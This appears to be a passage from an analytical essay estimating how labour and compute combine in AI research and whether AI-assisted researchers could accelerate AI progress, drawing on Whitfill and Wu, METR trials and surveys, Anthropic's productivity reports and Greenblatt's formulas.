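More factories would not avoid the problem, because people have to build them too. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes Intel's estimate that building one factory in Arizona would take about 10.5 million hours of labour, or about a year's work for 5,000 people.

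Slower chip engineering would, over enough years, greatly reduce the computing power that a dollar buys. If that power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 years. If chip engineers slow down so much that each doubling takes four years, it grows only 32-fold in the same period, and everyone else gets a thirty-second of the computing they would have had for the same money.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2023) examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributed between 49% and 94% of their improvement to computing power. It also found that these fields needed exponential growth in computing to improve at a steady rate. If so, doubling computing power every four years instead of every two would halve the part of their progress that comes from computers, rather than make them 32 times worse. Weather forecasting,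 for example, would take 20 years to get the improvement from computers that it would otherwise get in ten.

The chip engineers would also have to design each generation on weaker computers than they would otherwise have had. This might hinder them only slightly, because the chips would be simpler and need less simulation. An AI company that wanted as much compute as before could get it quickly only by buying more chips, and after 20 years it would need 32 times as many.

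## Estimates of how labour and compute combine in AI laboratories

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, measures how well an AI company could make up for a shortage of chips by hiring researchers, or for a shortage of researchers by buying chips. The figures from chip design were too rough to show whether σ is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ directly at AI companies and got two estimates, 2.58 and about zero, which have almost opposite implications for the effect of faster researchers.

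### What companies buy when compute gets cheaper

Like the rough estimate for Intel, the method compares growth in compute per person with the fall in compute's relative price. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to AI researchers' pay.

To estimate σ from this, we have to assume that companies do their research as cheaply as they can. Combined with the constant-elasticity formula, this gives

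ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is their pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. So σ is the slope of a line that relates compute per researcher to the relative price. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, companies should respond as follows.

| σ | Compute per researcher | Spending on compute relative to staff |
|---|---|---|
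| 0 | Unchanged | Halves |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | Falls by about 30% |
| 1 | Twice as much | Unchanged |
| 2.58 | 6 times as much | Triples |

Whitfill and Wu collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but the years they list for the four companies add up to 25. Their estimates control for lasting differences between companies, so they are based on changes within each company over time.

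With K measured as raw compute, σ came out at 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments. They measured this number as research compute divided by training compute, which changes the equation to

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln(training compute) + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even if σ were about 0.7, the top of its plausible range, labour and experiments would still be complements.

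At a σ of zero, making researchers 50 times slower would cut research effort 50-fold, but making them 50 times faster would not increase it unless the company could also run more experiments. With a σ of 2.58 and equal weights on labour and compute, making researchers 50 times faster would alone increase research effort 19-fold.

### Why one dataset gives opposite answers

An invented company shows how this can happen. Suppose that the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages. The company keeps the same staff but uses 380 times as much compute for research, and 380 times as much for training. Compute per researcher has risen much more than its price has fallen, so

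σ = ln 380 / ln 10 ≈ 2.58

Measuring the same company's research in near-frontier experiments instead gives an elasticity of substitution, σ, of zero. Each experiment takes 380 times as much compute as before. Relative to wages, compute costs a tenth as much, so an experiment costs 38 times as much. The company still runs as many experiments per researcher as it used to, so this large price rise hasn't led it to use people instead.

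Both calculations cover the same purchases, but they differ on whether the compute needed for an informative experiment became cheaper or more expensive. It became much cheaper if a small run is as informative as ever, but much more expensive if experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

Whitfill and Wu see advantages in each version. The raw-compute version has better data. But if it were the right model, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. This test is weaker than it seems, because they calculated research compute from training compute. Any error in the training figures therefore enters both sides of the equation and could change the estimate even if the raw-compute model were correct.

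### Research compute as a third of training compute

The figure for research compute is the least reliable. A press report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training, and Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to all four companies in every year. They call research compute the coarsest of their variables and warn that it could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

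The assumption undermines that estimate more than an ordinary measurement error would. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. K also adds no information beyond training compute, which is already on the right-hand side of the equation. The estimate of σ then depends only on whether companies had fewer staff when people were more expensive relative to compute, after allowing for changes in training compute. A value near zero means that relative prices made little difference to staff numbers, and the estimate would have been the same whatever the companies had done with their experiments.

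The effect of this assumption depends on how much the true ratio of research compute to training compute changed. In the invented example, a threefold fall in the ratio would make the two values of σ about 2.1 and 0.3, and a tenfold fall would make them about 1.6 and 0.6. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from this one assumption.

Epoch AI has looked more closely at OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024. Press reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was only one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI guessed two years, which makes the full amount $2 billion. Since outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of spending on research and development (R&D). It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released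 cost about $500 million, which would mean that the other 90% went to experiments and other development work.

Whitfill and Wu took their training figures from a database of published models, so the figures roughly correspond to the final runs. A third of $500 million is under $170 million, whereas the rest of OpenAI's R&D compute cost about $4.5 billion. Their figure for research compute may therefore be about 27 times too low. This error biases σ only if it grew or shrank over time, because an error that is the same every year changes only the constant in the equation.

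The ratio differs between companies. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. The rest of R&D compute cost about 9 times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, 7 times as much at Z.ai and 3 times as much at MiniMax. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because it can learn from the leaders, which fits MiniMax but not Z.ai. Each estimate covers only about a year, so we can't tell from them whether the ratio changed between 2014 and 2024.

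These percentages are also shares of spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the operations performed, because failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs leave chips idle more often than in final runs.

### Staff, pay and other checks

The staff figures count everyone at a company, including people in sales and administration. This doesn't matter if researchers were always the same fraction of the staff. But a company that started selling products during the period probably hired more people outside research. Compute per researcher would then have grown faster than the data show, and the raw-compute estimate of σ would be too low.

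Company accounts gave reliable figures for average pay at DeepMind up to 2023 and at OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, news reports and salary websites, and assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay. If stock and bonuses became a larger part of total pay over time, this assumption understates the rise in pay, which would make their estimate of σ too high.

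They also repeated the calculation with different data and methods.

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for the right-hand column but not quite for the left, where the estimate of 0.89 is on the other side of 1. With equal weights, making researchers 50 times faster would produce a gain of less than sixfold at 0.89, instead of 19-fold. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of about 0.7, so it is too imprecise to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

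If AI researchers become more productive, companies may both pay them more and give them more compute, without either change causing the other. The estimate in the last row reduces this problem by using general wages in the area to predict relative prices. Those wages affect what an AI company has to pay but presumably don't affect how AI research works.

The problem with the Intel estimate remains, because companies also buy more computing for reasons other than its price. AI companies trained larger models because larger models worked better. If some of the growth in compute would have happened at constant prices, the raw-compute estimate attributes too much of that growth to substitution. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that much of the variation in their data comes from companies expanding their training compute.

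Because the model treats all researchers as alike, even perfect data of this kind would describe only their number, not their speed or ability. This matters especially for the near-frontier version, which holds constant how much researchers can learn from a small run. If more capable researchers could learn as much from runs a tenth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments. Ability could therefore matter a great deal even if σ were zero.

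In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings on substitution inconclusive, which seems right. The value of 2.58 is at least an estimate, though probably a biased one, of how companies' use of compute changed as its price fell. The value near zero mostly follows from assuming that the number of experiments is constant.

### Estimating the value of labour from budgets

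Researchers can also estimate how much labour matters from a company's budget, without measuring how its purchases changed over time. Suppose a company spends $75 million on research compute and $25 million on staff. Adding 1% more compute would cost $750,000, and adding 1% more staff would cost $250,000. If the company has divided its budget well, an extra dollar adds the same amount of research effort whether it goes to compute or staff, so 1% more compute must add three times as much as 1% more staff. If 1% more of both would raise research effort by 1%, the elasticities must be 0.75 for compute and 0.25 for staff, the same as their shares of spending.

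In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff, according to Epoch AI. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute and $72 million on staff. Staff made up 25% of the combined amount at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai. The staff figures include people who do no research, so the share for research labour alone is lower.

The figures for Anthropic are less certain, because they come from press reports of its projections. Its projected spending for 2025 was about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.9 billion on everything other than compute. Even if all $2.9 billion had gone to researchers, their share of the combined total would have been only 41%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an older estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing models.

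A cost share describes only small changes from the present budget, so a labour share of about a quarter does not show that slower researchers would do little harm. The table shows what happens to research effort with a labour share of 25% and different values of σ.

| σ | Researchers 10% slower | Researchers 50 times slower | Researchers 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7% less effort | 13 times less | 1.3 times as much |
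| 0.71 | 2.6% less | 5.3 times less | 1.7 times as much |
| 1 | 2.6% less | 2.7 times less | 2.7 times as much |
| 2.58 | 2.5% less | 1.5 times less | 7.7 times as much |

All four rows fit the same budget. Their estimates are nearly the same for a 10% slowdown but differ almost ninefold for a 50-fold slowdown. So we can use the share instead of σ for small changes, but we still need σ for large ones, such as Greenblatt's civilization or very fast AI researchers.

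The table also assumes that making researchers faster has the same effect as a proportionate increase in staff. But companies pay for people, and each extra person adds less because of the parallelization penalty, so staff's share of the budget probably understates how much speed matters. For example, if λ is 0.5 and σ is 1, a company that spends a quarter of its budget on staff would have an elasticity of research effort with respect to speed of 0.4 instead of 0.25. A 10% slowdown would then reduce research effort by about 4%.

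AI companies probably haven't divided their budgets so well, either. They have been growing too fast to find the best mix, and their spending understates the value of compute to them when they can't buy all the chips they want at the going price. Cunningham and colleagues reply that spending still reflects what companies believe each input is worth. Those beliefs are useful evidence because managers see much more of the research than outsiders do, but managers have no experience of researchers working at a fiftieth of their usual speed.

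Budget shares recorded over many years would help more, because they would show whether compute's share grows as it gets cheaper. Total spending on compute has grown. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But this spending includes the cost of serving customers, and σ can't be estimated from it without a matching series for research staff.

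The division between labour and compute is also becoming less clear. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This is spending on compute that does work programmers used to do. Unless companies report it separately, their accounts will understate the importance of labour. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this spending. Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, which largely avoids the problem.

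### Methods that work better at larger scale

The choice between raw compute and near-frontier experiments depends on whether better methods show their value in small runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this on past inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to find out which inventions were responsible for an efficiency gain that an earlier study had estimated: better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

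Researchers began with a small modern Transformer and replaced one improved component at a time with its older version. Each time, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes tested, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

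They then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Undoing most of the improvements made since 2017 raised the compute needed by about the same proportion at every size. The exception was the Transformer, whose advantage over the LSTM grew with model size.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the much larger models of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from two changes, the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. Both changes save more compute in larger models.

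The second change shows how small experiments can mislead researchers. A rule published in 2020 allocated too much of the extra compute to larger models and too little to more text. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. At the sizes tested in 2020, the old rule and its 2022 replacement work about equally well, so more experiments at those sizes might not have revealed the difference. At the scale used in 2023, the new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

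The minor improvements support the opposite view, because researchers could have found and measured them in small models. They save the same proportion of compute at every size Gundlach and colleagues tested.

By extrapolation, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 to about 350-fold at the scale of 2023. That growth needed more compute and engineers who could use it, but no new invention. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress would therefore have continued for a while without new ideas, as long as compute kept growing. Whatever the value of σ, slower AI researchers would slow progress less over a few years than if all algorithmic progress came from new ideas.

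This argument depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments were thousands of times smaller than those of 2023, so a small error in the measured trend would become a large one at the 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know which rule for dividing compute most companies used.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of what dependence on scale could mean. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

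capability = min(A, T) · T

If A and T both start at 1, raising A to 10 doesn't increase capability, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising both to 10 multiplies capability by 100. In that case, very fast researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making usable progress.

They also explain why the past may exaggerate this danger. Researchers expected compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in very large models. Researchers who knew compute would stay fixed would instead look for methods that make the most of small runs, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. Nobody can tell from the history of a field with rapidly growing compute how well that would work.

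### Experiments on research itself

Researchers could measure σ directly by deliberately varying labour and compute. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomizing only compute, while Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomize both across teams. Random allocation would remove the main weakness of the price data, because a team's compute would no longer depend on how promising its work was.

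Such an experiment would be expensive, and a company would probably need many teams to learn much from it, because a single lucky discovery could outweigh the effect of a larger budget. Teams in the same company also tell each other what they find, which would make their results harder to compare. The results would depend on how long the experiment lasted, since a team that suddenly got ten times as many chips might waste most of them in the first month but learn to use them well within a year.

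A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, and twice as much of both. In principle, the three answers are enough to find the weight on compute, the value of σ, and how far progress rises with total research effort, but doubling is too small a change to distinguish most values of σ. The table shows how much research effort would rise with more labour and the same compute, if labour and compute have equal weight.

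| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 33% more | 1.8 times as much |
| 0.71 | 38% more | 2.4 times as much |
| 1 | 41% more | 3.2 times as much |
| 2.58 | 47% more | 4.6 times as much |

A manager might know whether more researchers would help at all, which would be a good test of the near-frontier estimate. Probably nobody could tell a 38% gain from a 41% one. Asking about ten times the labour would separate the answers better, but managers would be guessing, since few of them have seen that situation.

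Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI systems in place of human researchers in the randomized experiment. This would be cheaper, and it could measure the effect of serial speed separately from ability and the number of researchers, which no study of staff numbers can do. A company could run the same AI system at full speed for some projects and at a tenth of the speed for others, with the same chips for experiments. Replacing the system with a weaker one at the same speed would measure the effect of ability.

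However, today's AI systems may be poor substitutes for human researchers in such experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at around $2,500 for each 1% gain. If an agent runs out of ideas, making it faster won't help, however much compute it has. An experiment with such agents could therefore make speed look much less valuable than it would be for researchers who still had good ideas to try.

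## What happens to AI progress when researchers are made faster

AI tools are now speeding up researchers at AI companies, though nobody has tested the effect of slowing them down. AI progress should be getting faster if it is limited by how fast people work, but writing code faster may hardly change it if the limit is how fast experiments can be run.

### What researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills and thought 30 times as fast. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies. The researchers guessed that AI progress would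 be 2 to 20 times as fast, but stressed that they were very unsure.

The scenario multiplies labour by 900, but 30 copies add less than a further thirtyfold gain in speed would. With a λ between 0.4 and 0.7, the copies would contribute roughly 120 to 320 times as much as the present staff. If labour and compute have equal weight, progress would then be about twice as fast with a σ of 0.5, and 11 to 18 times as fast with a σ of 1. The disagreement among the five researchers was therefore about as wide as the range of these results.

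Most of them thought the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for chips. Another could list many things worth trying, such as changing the numerical precision or the training data, but testing any of them would take compute. As another example of a method that small models might be too weak to test, one said that training on human feedback works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

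The interviewees disagreed about how much better anyone could get at choosing experiments. One thought that many people are already very good at it, and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case better choices could help a great deal. A researcher may also design and run an experiment before realizing that the question was misguided, and one interviewee thought that avoiding such mistakes would save a lot of compute.

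Small experiments would speed up the most, because most of the time they take is spent writing code. One researcher added that a company short of compute would have its AI workers earn money to buy more. The shortage might then be temporary, although new chips would still take time to arrive.

Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional networks and thinks they mainly represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place before coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves, came into wide use. David Owen's interviews for Epoch AI, published in August 2024, are from the same period. Owen asked about an earlier step, namely which tasks make up AI research and when AI might automate them.

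By July 2025, AI companies were routinely using their best models to help build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held that month with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off.

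Part of the trouble was that they were imagining different kinds of automation. AI might take over more and more of the research, with each gain in speed helping it to take over the rest. It might also automate just as much but slow down anyway, because the research yields too little new capability to sustain the process. Some tasks might be hard to automate and limit the speed of the whole, as in Amdahl's law. Or researchers might keep finding that progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. In that case people would remain essential even if progress became very fast, a possibility that Tadepalli's fixed list of tasks leaves out.

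Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because both sides can explain away evidence against them. When AI models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics blame limited intelligence, while optimists blame poor software that someone will soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, optimists see the start of an acceleration, while sceptics think those tasks were unusually easy to specify and check. This makes forecasting harder, but it shouldn't prevent anyone from measuring how much faster researchers work today.

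### How much faster people work

The most careful measurements come from METR's controlled trials. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

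METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who work on something else while an agent is running also can't easily say how long either task took.

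Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and distinguished the speed of their work from its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart might hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. On one version of the question, the median answer was 1.3 times as much value for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and, as a forecast, 2.5 times for March 2027.

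About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unusual. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong such estimates had been before. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

METR also tried a cheaper method on seven of its own technical staff. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 of their coding sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff had actually spent. They cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, so they are weak evidence of the time saved over a whole working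 week.

The largest figures come from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams, described in the company's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an earlier Anthropic report, also warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

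Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

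### From eight times the code to research output

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code could mean for research. The modelling choices are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them. He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

research output = (code)^β · (other work)^(1−β)

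Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with code, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83 times as much research output.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work, but the result barely changes with other values. (This elasticity describes how one person divides a working day, and is separate from σ between labour and compute.)

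| Elasticity between code and other work | Code written per hour | Share of time spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times as much | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will have shifted time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must have become extremely productive per hour of coding, which also freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will have spent more time coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the increase. The gain in research output is about the same in both cases. If code and other work were perfect complements, researchers would never have wanted more than twice as much code as before, however little time it took to write.

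Kwa then allows for AI helping more with unimportant code than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. If its code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, a rough figure from METR's first trial, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and research output roughly doubles. Kwa's own central estimate is 2.5.

The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best serves their research. This is doubtful, because writing code with AI can be more fun than their other work, so they may do too much of it. On GitHub, AI tools raised commits far more than releases, which suggests that a lot of the extra code doesn't lead to released software. Kwa accepts that such effects could bring the gain below twofold, but thinks they would have to be very large.

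In September 2026, Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings the company produced with its own models. A share of the work can't easily be converted into a speed-up. If Claude took over 26% of a fixed amount of work and did it instantly, the work would get done only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also leads projects that nobody would have had time for, the gain could be larger, but those projects may be less valuable.

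### Has AI progress itself become faster?

Anthropic published its tests of Mythos Preview in a system card in April 2026. According to Kwa, the card put the effect of AI "well short of" a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's AI progress. It also said that AI helped mostly with engineering and less with research judgment. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so outsiders can't check the assessment.

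The Epoch Capabilities Index, a more open measure from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, with no clear acceleration as coding agents spread. It had begun to rise much faster in spring 2024, before researchers had such agents, so something else must have caused that change.

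Mythos Preview looked like a sudden jump when it appeared. Its score came from a version of the index that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) distinguishes from Epoch AI's public one. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the jump, suggests that Mythos Preview may simply be a larger model than its predecessors, in which case progress could slow again. It also suggests that Anthropic may have optimized more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally.

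Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. The company's own examples don't suggest that coding agents caused this apparent acceleration. Its best model could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year, when researchers had little help from agents, and eightfold in the second, when they had much more. Mythos Preview may have done better, but METR could say only that it managed at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of its tests.

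### Why a fourfold gain per person may be a small gain overall

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt distinguishes several meanings of "four times as productive". It could mean that AI is as useful as making everyone at the company work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having four times as many people, which is worth much less. With a λ of 0.55, four times as many people would be worth the same as everyone working 2.1 times as fast. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which may be worth less still if people chose that work because AI made it easy.

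Greenblatt doubts that Anthropic's staff had become four times as fast in the first sense, and guesses 1.55 times. Even a true fourfold gain wouldn't make progress four times as fast, because research also needs compute. He suggests

speed of algorithmic research = (speed of labour)^0.55 · (experimental compute)^0.45

With the same compute, a fourfold gain in the speed of labour makes algorithmic research 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't immediately affect. Overall progress is then

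(2/3 × 2.1) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast

The table applies the same steps to the other estimates. It treats them all as gains in speed, which probably overstates most of them.

| Estimate | Gain per person | Algorithmic research | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| METR's survey, highest median | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
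| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

None of these gains would double the pace of AI progress, so they are all compatible with Anthropic's assessment. But the exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour. That range would put the result of a fourfold gain between 1.3 and 2.1.

Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree much more about what would happen next. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of AI progress would take a gain of about 5.3 times per person. Anthropic estimated that it would take a gain roughly ten times as large as the one it saw, or about fortyfold. Greenblatt's formula would give the same result if the exponent on labour were about 0.25, which is just below his range but close to the share of R&D spending that goes to staff at MiniMax and Z.ai. If Anthropic is right,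 its researchers could become many times faster without AI progress reaching the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

### Four ways to explain the steady index

The simplest explanation is that people exaggerate how much faster they've become. In METR's first trial, developers' estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points, even though they were judging tasks they had just done. If researchers at AI companies are only 1.2 or 1.3 times as fast as before, there isn't much acceleration to detect.

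Another possibility is that the gains are real but compute limits what researchers can do with them. Researchers would write experiments faster but still wait for the same chips. Results from cheap experiments also may not hold up at larger scale, as one Anthropic project shows. The company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, but their method didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

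AI has also helped less with judgment than with carrying out experiments. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which knew how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If learning more from the same compute depends on good judgment, faster coding will raise progress less than the time it saves would suggest.

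New ideas may also be getting harder to find. Greenblatt's formula describes the speed of research at one moment and leaves this out. If AI progress as a whole were 1.75 times as fast, the index should be rising by almost 25 points a year instead of 14, which would be hard to miss. But if AI's help had grown steadily over two years, from nothing to a fourfold gain per person, research effort would have grown by an extra 46% a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency grows as fast as research effort in the long run, and that tripling either efficiency or training compute adds about 7 points to the index. On those assumptions, efficiency would grow up to 4.4-fold a year instead of threefold, which would add at most 2.5 points a year to the index. Epoch AI's own estimates of the trend differ by about a point a year, so an acceleration of this size would be easy to overlook.

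The steady index is therefore good evidence against a very large acceleration, but it does little to rule out a smaller one from faster researchers. Compute growth makes the effect even harder to see. Kwa calculates that, with Greenblatt's exponent, tripling compute every year would by itself raise research input about 1.6-fold a year.

Finally, the gain may be too recent to show up in Epoch AI's scores. The researchers in Anthropic's poll were describing their work in March 2026, and they still had to turn faster experiments into better methods, and those methods into a trained and tested model. If most of the gain came with Mythos Preview, few of the models that Epoch AI had scored by September can have benefited from it fully. METR's respondents put their gain in early 2025 at only 1.3 times. If people had already been twice as fast by then, the delay couldn't explain much.

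All four explanations probably contribute. Delay is the easiest to test, because it implies that the index should speed up during 2027 even if AI tools stop improving.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

AI could speed up research without setting off a lasting acceleration. Like Tadepalli, Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or compute, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires that

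a · b · c > 1

- a is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.
- b is the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch index.
- c is the number of index points gained when the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by 1, which means that efficiency grows about 2.7-fold.

If progress is steady, a equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. (In Jones's equation, this ratio is λ/(1 − φ).) Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency, the number of staff and experimental compute all to be tripling every year, so

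a = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

They get c from how scores on the index rise with training compute. When compute grows 2.7-fold, the score rises by about 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so they set c to 6.5.

The condition then becomes 1 · b · 6.5 > 1, or

b > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

So each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, just switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

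There is almost no direct evidence about b, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the poll. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points,

b = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

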